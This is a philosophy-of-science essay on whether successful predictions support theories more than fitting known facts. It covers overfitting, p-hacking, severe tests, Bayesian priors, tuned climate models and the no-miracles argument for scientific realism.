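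0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

provided that an overfitted theory which succeeds once has only been lucky. For Annie's theory it is 0.5. This is a gap of the kind that Barnes's heir was looking for, and it comes entirely from our ignorance of how careful the two scientists were.

If we learn that Annie did guard against overfitting, the advantage can pass to her, because she fitted her theory to more data. With twice as many data points as Penny used, the typical error in her estimate of a parameter is about 30% smaller. (Penny can catch up by fitting her theory again to the whole set, which turns her predictions into accommodations and makes the theory better.)

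Seeing the theory may not be enough, though. An Akaike score counts only the parameters in the formula that Annie reports. If she tried 40 formulas with two parameters each and kept the one that fitted best, she had far more freedom to fit the data than two parameters would give her, much as if she had searched the data for chance associations. Readers who don't know about the other 39 will think her theory is better than it is. They would be safer with Penny's theory, as long as Penny settled on one formula before she saw the second part of the data.

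Hitchcock and Sober think their argument extends beyond curves. The claim that the Earth is at the center, or that the Sun is, works like a family of curves, and astronomers fill in the details by adjusting parameters. Hitchcock and Sober take no position on how often real science resembles each of their cases. We seem fairly often not to know a broad theory's score. For example, there is no agreed count of the adjustable parameters in the phlogiston theory, so nobody can calculate its score.

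### More of the same

Akaike's estimate holds only under certain conditions. According to Steele and Werndl, the main ones are that the data points are independent and that they all come from the same source, which must not change between the old data and the new. There are also further technical assumptions. Even when all of these hold, the estimate is right only on average, so the curve with the better score will sometimes predict worse.

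The score applies only to new data from the same source as the old data. If all 20 weights were under a kilogram, it estimates how well the line will predict results for other weights under a kilogram, but not for a weight of 50 kilograms, which may permanently stretch or snap the spring. Similarly, Einstein could not have used a score calculated from the orbits of planets to estimate how well his theory would predict the bending of starlight.

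Douglas and Magnus argue that scientists often can't tell whether the conditions the Akaike score relies on hold, and that a successful prediction of data nobody had yet seen is therefore better than a good score. Syrjänen replies that scientists could use cross-validation, which works with almost any statistical method. But cross-validation also assumes independent data from a single source, as Steele and Werndl point out, so scientists would still face the problem of telling whether its conditions hold.

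One of Syrjänen's own examples supports Douglas and Magnus. In 2017 Liem and colleagues built a statistical model that estimates a person's age from brain scans. Its error was around four years in cross-validation, but twice as large on scans made in another country with a different scanner. Refitting the model with some of these scans included reduced the error, and Syrjänen concludes that researchers should fit their models to data from several sources. That is good advice, but Liem and colleagues found the problem only by testing the model on data it had not been fitted to.

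### Is prediction any safer?

*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) describes prediction as insurance against overfitting and other questionable research practices. In his thesis and a 2023 article, Syrjänen agrees that accommodating known facts can lead to these problems, but he doubts that prediction protects much against them. He argues that there isn't yet enough evidence to conclude that scientists should generally trust predictions more than accommodations.

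One of his reasons is that scientists have better ways to avoid fitting noise. A larger data set resembles the world more closely, so even a very flexible formula is less likely to fit the noise. He compares a researcher who fits a model to 200 data points and successfully predicts another 200 with one who fits a model to all 400. Both use cross-validation and publish their models, which are about equally simple. He sees no reason to prefer the first model and thinks the second may be slightly better. Even if we know nothing about the methods, he would prefer a fairly simple model fitted to 500 points to one fitted to 100 that then predicted 100 more.

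This is sound advice for someone planning a study, but it is less helpful to someone reading a finished one, who can't add 300 data points to it. Syrjänen accepts that prediction may have a small advantage when the sample is small, the effect is weak, and the methods are unclear, as is unfortunately the case in much published research.

Syrjänen's other main reason is that prediction has its own problems. In many fields, researchers count a result as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Someone who has predicted an effect has a motive to work on the data until they pass this test, which is called p-hacking. Dellsén's case for trusting accommodated data rests on the same motive. A researcher might leave out inconvenient measurements, or check the results as they come in and stop as soon as they look good. Stopping like this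 can raise the rate of false positives from 5% to 20%, according to a simulation that Syrjänen cites. He thinks fabrication is too rare to matter much, probably under 2%, but the milder practices are common. In a survey of social and personality psychologists, 66% admitted that they had at least once looked at their results before deciding whether to collect more data, and 58% that they had dropped data after checking what difference it made. In other surveys, about 43% of researchers admitted that they had at least once presented a hypothesis as a prediction when they had thought of it afterwards.

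Syrjänen uses a 2019 simulation by Murphy and Aguinis to compare how much two kinds of misbehavior inflate published effects. The true effect size is 0.20, each study has 100 participants, and 40% of researchers misbehave by choosing the best of ten results. The average published effect rises to 0.258 when they pick the result that best supports a hypothesis they already had, and to 0.264 when they pick the strongest result and invent a hypothesis for it. This tiny difference becomes large only if 80% of researchers misbehave and those who invent hypotheses can draw on results from the whole field. The averages are then 0.316 and 0.417, so accommodation is clearly worse, but Syrjänen doubts that so many researchers behave this way.

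Journals can make things worse by preferring surprising successes. Syrjänen cites an estimate that only 9% of the effects that social psychologists test for are real, which would be 90 out of every 1,000 predicted effects. If studies detect half of those, 45 predictions succeed because they are true, while about 46 of the 910 false ones succeed by chance. About half of the successful predictions are then false, even without any cheating. Syrjänen suggests that accommodation could be more trustworthy than prediction in such a field if researchers invent hypotheses after seeing the data only when the data are very strong. He admits that this is speculation. A shortage of real effects makes accommodations less reliable too, and a poor record for predictions doesn't show that accommodations have a better one.

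Most of this evidence comes from psychology and management research, where a single researcher often makes the prediction, collects the data and decides how to analyze them, a combination that p-hacking requires. By contrast, Lecoq de Boisbaudran hadn't heard of Mendeleev's prediction when he discovered gallium, so he could not have adjusted his discovery to suit it. Syrjänen's argument against trusting predictions is therefore strong when scientists test their own, and weaker when someone else tests them.

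Syrjänen makes one exception, for models so complicated that nobody can work out why they succeed. Climate models represent some processes, such as cloud formation, only roughly, and scientists tune them by adjusting parameters until the results match past records. A good match may mean that the model represents the climate well, or that two errors cancel out. Publishing the model doesn't help, because even its builders can't tell which it is. He agrees with the philosophers Mathias Frisch and Eric Winsberg that, in such cases, success on new data is better evidence than a good fit to the data used for tuning. He still considers it weak evidence, because the data for both tuning and testing come from a climate with roughly today's level of carbon dioxide, while the forecasts people most want are for a climate with much more.

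## When do known facts support a theory just as well?

Some philosophers have held that facts used to build a theory give it no support, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the null support thesis. This is far stronger than the claim that such facts give less support, and it would leave much of science without evidence. For example, physicists routinely use measurements to set a constant in an equation and then cite the same measurements as evidence for the equation.

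### Giere's argument

Giere, in *Testing Theoretical Hypotheses*, treats a good test as a procedure that will probably lead scientists to accept a hypothesis if it is true and to reject it if it is false. He applies this to Fresnel's wave theory of light. Fresnel already knew the pattern of fringes beside a straight edge, and he refused to consider any model that gave the wrong pattern. Any model he put forward was therefore almost certain to fit the fringes, even if it was wrong about how light behaves elsewhere. The bright spot behind a disc had not guided his choice of model, and Poisson thought no such spot existed, so a false model would very probably have failed that test. Giere later wrote, more generally, that facts built into a hypothesis "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis even if it were wildly mistaken".

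This argument doesn't depend on when a fact was discovered. Giere imagines that an earlier observer had reported the bright spot in print, and that one of the judges had read about it but Fresnel hadn't. The spot would then have tested the theory just as well. If Fresnel had known about the spot, built his model to produce it and kept silent, he would have deceived the judges, much like the pretender who predicts results she already has. Giere grants that knowing a fact does no harm unless the theorist uses it. He still prefers facts that the theorist didn't know, because it is hard to be sure that she didn't use the ones she knew.

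Howson (1990), in *Fitting your theory to the facts*, objected that Giere confuses an experiment with its result. An experiment can have a chance of refuting a hypothesis because it can come out in several ways, but a particular result either contradicts the hypothesis or doesn't.

Howson's counterexample uses an urn of black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Suppose someone draws a ticket 1,000 times, noting its color and putting it back each time. 620 of the draws are black, and she proposes that between 59% and 65% of the tickets in the urn are black. The draws are excellent evidence for this hypothesis, even though she used them to form it.

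Mayo gives an even simpler case in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*. She adds up the SAT scores of the students in her logic class, divides by the number of students, and concludes that the average is 1121. Asking for further tests would be absurd. She thinks Giere's argument confuses "no matter what the data are" with "no matter whether the hypothesis is true". Her hypothesis was bound to fit the scores whatever they were, but a false claim about the average would not have fitted them.

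These examples refute the null support thesis, but they differ in how much they help us predict new facts. An average of 1121 implies nothing about next year's class. The urn hypothesis forecasts the next 1,000 draws well because we already have reason to believe that every draw has the same chance of being black, and we use the data only to estimate that chance. If somebody were changing the tickets between draws, the same 620 black tickets would be a poor guide to later draws.

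Bayes' theorem also seemed to imply that known facts can't support a theory. The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that if scientists are certain of a fact E, its probability is 1 whether or not a theory T is true, so P(T | E) equals P(T) and E can't support T. This would rule out Mercury's orbit as evidence for general relativity. Howson responded by using the probabilities we would have if we didn't know E. In *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, Julia Mortera and William Thompson give a similar answer using a lottery, where we may know that John won yet still think he was very unlikely to win if the draw was fair. They cite a calculation in which Mercury's orbit favors Einstein's theory over Newton's by about 30 to 1.

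### Severe tests

Mayo believes that people who ask for novel facts really want severe tests. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it fits the results and probably would not have fit them if it were false. She imagines a test that rings a bell when a hypothesis passes and sounds a buzzer when it fails. If scientists always build the hypothesis to fit the data, the bell will ring every time, but this is harmless as long as it rarely rings for a false hypothesis.

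An opinion pollster's estimate always fits the sample it is based on. If 45% of a random sample approve of the president, the pollster might report that between 42% and 48% of the country does. With a standard margin of error, this method is still right about the country 95 times in 100. Mayo compares this with a wishful pollster who reports at least 50% approval whatever the sample shows. His estimate isn't fitted to the data, but his method is bad because it so easily gives false answers.

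Mayo's account also explains why we trust some explanations after the event and not others. Within a day of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing in New York, 19 callers had claimed responsibility. They called after the first news reports, when anyone could have made the claim, guilty or not. Investigators also worked backwards from known evidence, using an identification number on a piece of a van to find the man who had rented the van. But the number would have been much less likely to lead to him if he had not been involved in the bombing.

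She applies the same idea to Fresnel's straight edge. Of his 125 measurements of the fringes, 115 differed from the theory by no more than a hundredth of a millimetre, and the largest difference was five hundredths. A badly mistaken theory would not have come so close so often, even if Fresnel had the fringes in mind throughout its development. This seems a better account of the measurements than Giere's. Requiring a model to give the right general pattern doesn't guarantee agreement to a hundredth of a millimetre unless the model has many adjustable quantities, and Fresnel's had only one.

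The standard is harder to apply when nobody can calculate how often a method goes wrong. Mayo's example is the claim that heat had damaged a mirror during the 1919 eclipse. Astronomers arrived at it partly from the results they then threw out, and Mayo thinks those results also supported it well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hudson replied that there were good reasons to doubt the claim, and that using data to construct a hypothesis is at least a reason for suspicion. Such a dispute would be easy to settle for a poll, because statisticians know the error rate, but nobody knows how often astronomers are right when they blame a mirror.

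Searching through many variables for associations fails Mayo's standard. One study compared a large number of infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits, such as nail biting and adjustment to school. Suppose there were ten experiences and ten traits, making 100 pairs, and each pair had a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. Even if no experience had any effect, the researchers would find about five "significant" associations. If the pairs were also independent, the chance of finding at least one would be over 99%.

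Hitchcock and Sober object that Mayo changes her definition of severity between the two examples. For the class average, she asks whether this particular hypothesis would have fitted the data if it were false, but for the infants she asks whether the search would have turned up any association at all. Mayo grants that she uses two versions but argues that both express one idea of severity. The choice matters because a link between weaning and nail biting can look well tested if we consider that pair alone but badly tested if we consider the whole search.

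### Better grounds from the start

Keynes thought the special value of prediction was "altogether imaginary". He argued that prediction seems valuable because someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has a reason for it. That hypothesis is then supported by both the reason and the data, while a hypothesis made up to fit the data is supported only by the data. If the early hypothesis was just a guess, he added, proposing it first adds no support.

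Howson's Bayesian version puts the difference in the prior probabilities, which are the probabilities that the theories had before the evidence came in. Suppose that two theories both imply a result that would otherwise have one chance in ten of occurring. The first theory has good independent grounds and a prior probability of 0.2. Somebody made up the second for the occasion, and its prior is 0.02. After the result, their probabilities are

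0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.71

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.17

The result multiplies the odds on each theory by ten. We end up trusting the first theory far more only because we trusted it more to begin with. On this view, people who admire a successful prediction credit the new evidence with support that came from earlier evidence.

Mayo disagrees. She holds that when a fit deserves less credit, it is because of a flaw in the testing process, not because of our priors. In an example from Mortera and Thompson, researchers scan a health study and notice that people who eat kumquats have better digestion. Suppose that they scanned 100 foods, that one of them really helps, and that the study flags 80% of the foods that help and 5% of those that don't. They can expect 0.8 true findings and about 5 false ones, so a given finding has a probability of about 0.14 of being true. If they had tested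 only foods that biochemists already suspected, and half of those really helped, the probability would be 0.94.

Howson can explain this difference by the low prior probability of a food picked at random, and Mayo by the error rate of the search. Their explanations disagree if biochemists already had good grounds to suspect kumquats and the researchers found the association by scanning anyway. On Howson's account, those grounds restore the finding's credibility, and the other 99 foods are irrelevant. The arithmetic supports Howson here. But Mayo's advice is safer for a reader who can't judge the biochemists' grounds and may suspect somebody thought of them after the scan.

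Keynes's explanation also gives prediction more weight than he seems to have intended, because it implies the view called weak predictivism. If hypotheses proposed before the evidence usually have better grounds, then learning that a hypothesis came before the evidence is a reason to trust it more, at least for people who don't know its grounds.

### Which part of the theory gets the support?

Worrall asks which part of a theory a fact supports. He divides a theory into a core and the more specific claims that scientists add to it. The core of the wave theory is that light is a regular disturbance travelling through some medium. This leaves open the wavelength of any particular kind of light. A physicist can find the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp by passing it through two narrow slits and measuring the bright fringes on a screen:

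wavelength = gap between fringes × gap between slits / distance to the screen

If the slits are 0.5 millimetres apart and the screen is a metre away, fringes 1.18 millimetres apart give a wavelength of 0.00059 millimetres. Worrall holds that the fringes support the theory with this wavelength filled in only if something else supports its core claim that light is a wave. He calls this conditional confirmation. The calculated wavelength gives someone who doubts that light is a wave no reason to change her mind.

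Once physicists have set the wavelength, they can't adjust it to suit the next experiment. The theory now implies that passing light from the same lamp through a single slit 0.1 millimetres wide will produce dark bands about 5.9 millimetres to either side of the center. If the bands are there, they support both the completed theory and its core outright. Worrall calls this unconditional confirmation.

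A fact can also support the core outright if it follows from the core with no parameters to set. Worrall, like Crupi, gives the example of the planets' backward motion, which follows almost directly from Copernicus's core. Ptolemy's followers had to set their epicycles to match the motion, so it supports their system only for people who already believe that the Earth stands still. Astronomers had known about the backward motion since antiquity, but Worrall stresses in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that it makes no difference whether the theory or the evidence came first.

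Philip Gosse's explanation of fossils is an example of conditional support. Gosse believed that God had created the Earth a few thousand years ago, and he said that God had created the fossils too. As Choi describes Worrall's view, the fossils give creationists a reason to accept Gosse's version of creationism but give nobody else a reason to become a creationist.

Worrall's account explains why the urn was an easy case. The draws set a free parameter, the proportion of black tickets, and nobody doubted the theory's core, which was that the draws were fair. On the same account, a fact that supports only a parameter's value gives no new reason to expect the theory to succeed where that parameter doesn't matter, but support for the core should help wherever the core applies.

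When a scientist uses part of a data set to set a parameter, the rest of the data can still support the theory. For example, a single gap between fringes is enough to set the wavelength of sodium light. If the next ten gaps are all the same width, as the wave theory requires, they are further successes for the theory's core, even though they come from the same photograph.

Choi also finds a difficulty in Worrall's claim that some facts follow "naturally" from a core. Worrall doesn't define "naturally", but he seems to mean that the extra assumptions needed are few and simple. In a mature science, experts may agree on which assumptions those are, but Choi doubts that they can in much of social science. In an example Choi takes from Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, a researcher expects Democrats to do better on a mathematics problem about health care and Republicans to do better on one about the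 military. If the effect appears only among men, he can say that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. Either way, he will have a theoretical reason for a choice he may have made because of the data.

### Tuning a climate model

Climate models are a harder test for these accounts because they combine well-supported physics with rough formulas whose settings scientists tune to past records. Many climate scientists say a match produced by tuning should not count in the model's favor. In 2013 Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl argued that this is too strict. In a Bayesian framework, they said, the same data can properly both tune and confirm a model, because each setting gives a slightly different hypothesis and the records support those that fit better over those that fit worse.

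On a Bayesian view, the data used to tune two models can even support one model's core over the other's. Suppose each model has ten equally plausible settings for clouds. Nine of the first model's settings reproduce the warming of the past century, but only one of the second model's does. Modelers can tune both models to match the warming, but its probability was 0.9 if the first core is right and 0.1 if the second is. The warming therefore favors the first core by nine to one.

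Frisch replied in 2015 by defending a weak predictivism about tuned models. The two-model example suggests one reason to trust a successful prediction more than a tuned match. Someone who sees only the tuned versions can't tell which model needed the lucky setting, because both match equally well. Running every version of each model would show which one did, but a model with 20 settings and three plausible values for each has about 3.5 billion versions. Steele and Werndl therefore seem right about what tuning could show in principle, and Frisch about what people can usually learn from a tuned model in practice.

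Worrall's distinction explains why a tuned match has some value but isn't very reassuring. The records support the chosen settings if the rest of the model is sound. This support is much stronger than the support fossils gave Gosse's theory, because physicists have plenty of other evidence for the conservation of energy and the laws that govern moving air. But that evidence doesn't cover the simplified cloud formulas, which forecasts also depend on. A feature of the climate that the model reproduces at every plausible setting would be better evidence for its core, even if scientists had known about the feature for years.

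### Could somebody have faked the data?

All of these arguments assume that the data are accurate. Dellsén doesn't, so he thinks accommodation has an advantage. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new form of radiation, N-rays, which supposedly made electric sparks look slightly brighter. More than 40 French scientists reported seeing the effect, although N-rays don't exist. At least some of these scientists seem to have been sincere. Dellsén counts their reports as unintentional fraud, because they saw what the theory had led them to expect.

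If scientists with a prediction to defend are more likely to distort their data, accommodated data are more likely to be accurate, and so give the hypothesis more support. Dellsén derives the last step from a rule by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey for updating on uncertain data:

new P(H) = P(H | D) × new P(D) + P(H | not D) × new P(not D)

H is the hypothesis and D the reported data. The probabilities on the right that are conditional on D or not D are the ones we held before the report. Suppose that H has a probability of 0.8 if the data are accurate and 0.3 if they aren't. If we are 98% sure of the accommodated data and 94% sure of the predicted data, the probability of H is 0.79 with the accommodated data and 0.77 with the predicted data. The gap is small unless we have serious doubts about the data. If we were only 70% sure of the predicted data, the probability of H would fall to 0.65.

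Dellsén cites an analysis of surveys in which 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data, and 14% said they knew of colleagues who had. Gregor Mendel's famous work on peas has also come under suspicion. His laws of inheritance implied that yellow peas should outnumber green ones by three to one, and he reported a ratio of 3.01 to 1. The statistician Ronald Fisher concluded in 1936 that somebody, perhaps an assistant, had falsified most of the data to agree with what Mendel expected. But if you collected the data yourself, you already know whether they are genuine, so the advantage of accommodation mostly disappears.

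Dellsén suggests that this could help reduce public distrust of climate science, because he thinks even ardent sceptics can't reasonably accuse scientists of faking the data used to tune a model. This seems too optimistic, since scientists expected carbon dioxide to warm the planet long before they compiled the temperature records they now use for tuning. A sceptic can therefore say they had a motive to fake them. Dellsén's argument works only if nobody had a stake in the result when the data were collected, but scientists often accommodate a fact to rescue a theory they have believed for years.

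Choi replies that preregistration gives predictions the same protection. Researchers who have publicly committed to a sample and an analysis have less room to manipulate the data, and journals that require preregistration often also require researchers to publish their raw data, which helps others detect fraud. He relies especially on Registered Reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone collects data. Two research teams found that these studies report positive results less often than ordinary ones. If the format made no difference, ordinary studies would have to test true hypotheses more than 90% of the time and detect more than 90% of real effects, which is implausible.

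Choi acknowledges that the evidence for ordinary preregistration is weaker. Researchers often depart from their registered plans, and one study found no sign that preregistration prevents p-hacking. Even a strict plan can't stop a researcher from inventing the measurements it calls for. Choi's reply therefore succeeds for the milder practices, which are also the common ones, but Dellsén's argument still has some force for outright fabrication.

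### The huge Samoan

Mortera and Thompson use a hypothetical murder case, closely based on a real one in California, to work out when the order of theory and evidence matters. Someone stabs a drug dealer in a park at night, and police arrest a man running away with the victim's blood on his clothes. He later says that he had only gone there to buy drugs, and that the killer was "a huge Samoan guy". About 1% of the local population are Pacific Islanders. Meanwhile, a DNA expert reports that the DNA in an unidentified stain at the scene is about 300 times more probable if it came from a Samoan than if it came from someone else.

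They analyze the case with a Bayesian network, a diagram of hypotheses and evidence with arrows showing which probabilities depend on which. They start with even odds that the defendant is the killer and add the evidence step by step.

| Evidence added | Probability that the defendant is the killer |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| He was running near the scene | 55% |
| He had the victim's blood on his clothes | 58% |
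| A witness saw nobody else nearby | 93% |
| He refused to answer police questions | 97% |
| He says that the killer was Samoan | 99% |
| The DNA report points to a Samoan | 84% |
| If he had not known about the report when he spoke | 36% |
| If he had known about it | Over 90% |

Most of the difference between the last two rows comes from Mortera and Thompson's assumption that a guilty man who knew about the report would certainly blame a Samoan, while one who didn't would have only a 5% chance of doing so. The defendant's statement is therefore 20 times more probable from an informed liar than from an uninformed one. Multiplying the 9 to 16 odds of guilt in the 36% case by 20 gives about 11 to 1, or 92%.

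These figures are their own judgments, and the result is sensitive to them. If they had given the uninformed liar a 1% chance of naming a Samoan, as they considered doing, in line with the Samoan share of the local population, the probability of guilt would have been about 10% instead of 36%. With either figure, the order matters a great deal because, as in science, somebody who knows the answer can make up a story that fits it.

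The order makes no such difference to the blood on the defendant's clothes. Its probability on each side's story hardly depends on whether the police found it before or after the lawyers settled on their theories. The case also doesn't show that new evidence is better than old, because if the defendant speaks after the DNA report, his statement is the new evidence and we should distrust it.

Mortera and Thompson conclude that whether the evidence came before or after the theory matters mainly when people may have shaped the evidence to fit the theory, or improperly shaped the theory to fit the evidence. Scientists can often prevent the first problem by not telling the people who take the measurements what the theory predicts. The second is harder to prevent, because a theorist is likely to know facts that are already in the textbooks. If she may have forced her theory to fit those facts,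 and nobody can tell from the theory itself, scientists will have to test it on other evidence.

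## Why should past novel success carry over to the future?

An engineer who relies on a theory wants it to be right about the next bridge, but its record covers only bridges that are already standing. She needs some reason to expect the record to continue. The usual reason is that the theory got new facts right because it is true, and a true theory will keep doing so. Some philosophers think they can justify the expectation without appealing to truth, because scientists drop the theories that fail. Others point to fruitfulness, a theory's capacity to be developed into better versions.

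### The no-miracles argument

Scientific realists believe that the best theories of the mature sciences are at least roughly true, even in what they imply about things nobody can observe. Hilary Putnam gave their best-known argument, called the no-miracles argument, in 1975. *The Coincidentalist Reply to the No-Miracles Argument* quotes the source of the name, Putnam's claim that every philosophy except realism would "make the success of science a miracle". Whewell had made much the same claim about Neptune, but Putnam's was about science as a whole.

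In 1988 Musgrave restricted the argument to novel successes, in a version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "ultimate argument" for realism. *Bayesian “No Miracles Argument” and the priors of truth* explains why realists need the restriction. The skill and patience of theorists can account for a theory's fit with known facts, and ordinary extrapolation can account for its success with new facts that resemble the old ones. That leaves novel successes of a new kind for truth to explain. (Leplin and Alai designed their definitions of novelty for this argument.)

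If the argument works, it gives a very broad reason to expect further success. A true theory of gravity is right about gravity everywhere, including in experiments nobody has thought of yet, as long as the auxiliary hypotheses are right too, but a false theory that shares some of its laws is right only where those laws apply. Rough truth is less reassuring, because a roughly true theory can have exceptions. Newton's theory is slightly wrong about Mercury, for example, and astronomers could not have known in advance where the exceptions would be.

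### How many theories are true to begin with?

Howson objected in 2000 that the no-miracles argument commits the base-rate fallacy, which is to judge a test result without asking how common the thing tested for is. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, set the argument out with numbers. Suppose that a current theory has a 0.9 probability of being successful, and that this probability would be 0.95 if the theory were true and 0.05 if it were false. A successful theory would then have a 0.997 probability of being true. But at those rates, 90% of theories can succeed only if about 94% of them are true, so starting from 0.9 means assuming nearly everything the argument was supposed to prove.

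Suppose instead that only 1% of candidate theories are true. Of 10,000 candidates, 100 are true and 95 of those pass a novel test, while 9,900 are false and 495 of those pass. So 95 of the 590 successful theories are true, or about 16%. The probability that a theory with one success will have another is

0.161 × 0.95 + 0.839 × 0.05 = 0.195

or about 20%. That is over three times the probability of success for an untested candidate, but an engineer would be unwise to build on it.

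A second success makes a large difference. About 90 of the true theories and 25 of the false ones pass both tests, so a theory with two successes has about a 78% chance of being true and a 76% chance of passing a third test.

This jump depends on the two tests being independent, so that a false theory that passed the first test still has only a 5% chance of passing the second. That assumption is weak, because a false theory may pass many tests of the same kind, or quite different ones if, as Mill suggested, it shares laws with the true theory. If a false theory that has passed once has a 60% chance of passing again, 297 false theories pass the second test along with the 90 true ones, and the probability that a theory which passed both is true is only 23%.

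The probability of a third success, however, is still 68% if the false theories keep their 60% chance of passing. Dependence between tests therefore mainly weakens the inference that the theory is true. It matters much less for predicting the next result, provided that the next test resembles the earlier ones. If the next test is of a new kind and the false theories' chance of passing returns to 5%, the probability of success drops to 26%.

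Nobody knows whether 1% is close to the real figure, and Magnus and Callender doubt that anyone could find out. They compare the case with a medical test for a disease that eventually causes unmistakable symptoms. Doctors can wait to see how many of the people who tested positive had the disease, but nothing comparable later reveals which successful theories are true. Counting only the theories that mature sciences now accept would not help, because scientists chose those theories partly for their success, so nearly all of them would be successful whether true or not. And if realists had an independent way of knowing that most current theories are true, they would not need the no-miracles argument.

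Several philosophers deny that there is any fallacy. *The 'No Miracles Argument' Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) replies that realists defend only well-established theories, not current theories in general. This helps only if scientists have grounds besides a theory's successes for treating it as well established. Otherwise the realist counts those successes twice. *The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* (2022) argues that people commit the fallacy only when they have access to the base rate, and that realists don't have it, but grants that a legitimate concern remains. The concern is serious because one success makes a theory 16% probable if the base rate is 1%, but 95% probable if the base rate is 50%. Someone who can't choose between those base rates can't tell whether to trust the theory, even if they have committed no fallacy.

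Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, objects that the charge wrongly assumes the theory was drawn at random from a population. That seems right about how theories come to be tested, since a new theory in physics usually has to agree with a good deal of established physics before anyone spends money on testing it. The share of true theories is therefore probably higher among those tested than among all the theories one could write down, but we still don't know how much higher, which is the question we started with.

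Howson (2013), in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument*, is not persuaded by an earlier attempt to rescue the argument and concludes that there is no realistic hope of reviving it. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, considers a defence by the philosopher Stathis Psillos, who appealed to cases where one can properly ignore the base rate. Dyck finds this defence inadequate and suggests that realists might do better to drop the probabilities and argue that truth is the best explanation of success. That would be less useful to someone deciding how far to rely on a theory, who needs at least a rough probability.

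### Counting the successes in a field

Another reply uses evidence that the numbers above don't include. The philosophers Cornelis Menke, Leah Henderson, Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann argue that Howson's objection applies only to arguments about a single theory. If we pick out a theory because it has succeeded, its success may be no more remarkable than that of a winning lottery ticket picked out after the draw. But Putnam was writing about the success of science in general. If a large share of the theories that scientists test in a field succeed, that is evidence about how many of the field's theories are true.

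The calculation runs the earlier one backwards:

share true = (success rate − success rate of false theories) / (success rate of true theories − success rate of false theories)

Suppose scientists in a field have tested 20 theories and eight have passed a novel test, a success rate of 0.4. With the same figures of 0.95 and 0.05 as before, the share of true theories is 0.35/0.9, or 39%. A new theory in the field therefore starts with a 39% chance of being true, rather than 1%. If it passes its first test, it is 92% likely to be true and 88% likely to pass another. If only 1% of the field's theories were true, we would expect about one of the 20 to have passed, rather than eight.

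This answers the charge that realists have to assume a base rate, but they still have to assume how often false theories succeed. If false theories in this field succeed 40% of the time, we would expect eight successes out of 20 even if none of the theories were true. A theory with one success might then have only a 40% chance of another.

We could tell these two cases apart by giving the eight successful theories a second novel test. About seven should pass if the realist's figures are right, and about three if all the theories are false and pass at random. But that count would already show how often theories with one novel success go on to have another, which is what we wanted to know, so we would no longer need the argument about truth.

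Such counts are hard to make. Magnus and Callender doubt that there is a neutral way to count theories, and ask how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were. Defenders of the frequency argument answer that realists don't need an exact count, because scientists have a general sense of how reliable the trusted theories in their field are. But that sense may be too favorable, because scientists learn their field from textbooks, which mostly leave out failed theories.

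### Survivors

Frost-Arnold, in *The No-Miracles Argument for Realism*, complains that scientific realism makes no new predictions of its own. Realists may not think it needs to, but the complaint matters here because believing a theory is true adds nothing to what we expect to observe. A physicist who believes that general relativity is true expects the same reading on every instrument as one who believes only that it is right about everything observable. Philosophers call a theory that is right about everything observable "empirically adequate", and Bas van Fraassen, the best-known critic of realism, thinks this is all we need to believe of a successful theory.

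In 1980 van Fraassen offered an explanation of scientific success that doesn't mention truth. A Darwinian, he wrote, doesn't ask why the mouse runs from its enemy, because species that failed to cope with their enemies no longer exist. Scientific theories also face fierce competition, and scientists discard the ones that fail, so it is no surprise that the ones we have are successful.

Realists reply that this explains why we have successful theories but not why any particular one succeeds. Leplin compares theories to Wimbledon finalists. The strict qualifying rounds explain why the finalists are great players, but not what makes any one of them great.

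*The Coincidentalist Reply to the No-Miracles Argument* answers with a story about a company called Psychics-R-Us. A customer secretly picks the number 137, and a psychic called Clara writes back with the right number. He is impressed until he learns that the company asked 100,000 people to guess and sent him one of the correct answers. About 100 of them would have been right by luck. It is still surprising that Clara in particular was right, but he has no good reason to think she is psychic. According to the paper, the success of any one theory might be a coincidence in the same way. The paper argues that if selection explains why science is so good at finding successful theories, nobody has to explain the success of each theory separately. It doesn't claim that selection does explain this.

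This is a clever reply to realists, but it makes survival look like a poor reason to expect more success. Nobody would trust Clara to guess the next number. In a variation the paper mentions, the customer enters his three digits one at a time, and the company eliminates the wrong guessers after each round. The people left at the end have three successes in a row, but if they were all guessing, only one in ten of them will get a fourth digit right, the same rate as the whole crowd on the first digit.

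Selection can do better than this if the candidates differ in some lasting way. Suppose that ten of the 100,000 really are psychic. After three digits, the ten remain along with about 100 lucky guessers, and about 18% of these survivors will get the fourth digit right. Of those who do, about 55% will get the fifth. A rising success rate among survivors shows that the tests have been selecting for a lasting trait, even if we don't know what it is. The base rate matters here too, since the success rate would rise much more slowly with only one psychic in the crowd. But we can check the success rate, unlike the number of true theories.

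Van Fraassen says that the surviving theories are those that "latched on to actual regularities in nature". If so, they will keep succeeding wherever and for as long as those regularities hold. The reason to expect further success is then the regularities themselves, and selection only helps scientists find theories that match them. *Grounding the Selectionist Explanation for the Success of Science* makes the related point that scientists can't tell whether a prediction has succeeded without some contact with the physical world. If scientists kept theories only because they were elegant, we could infer nothing about the next experiment from their survival.

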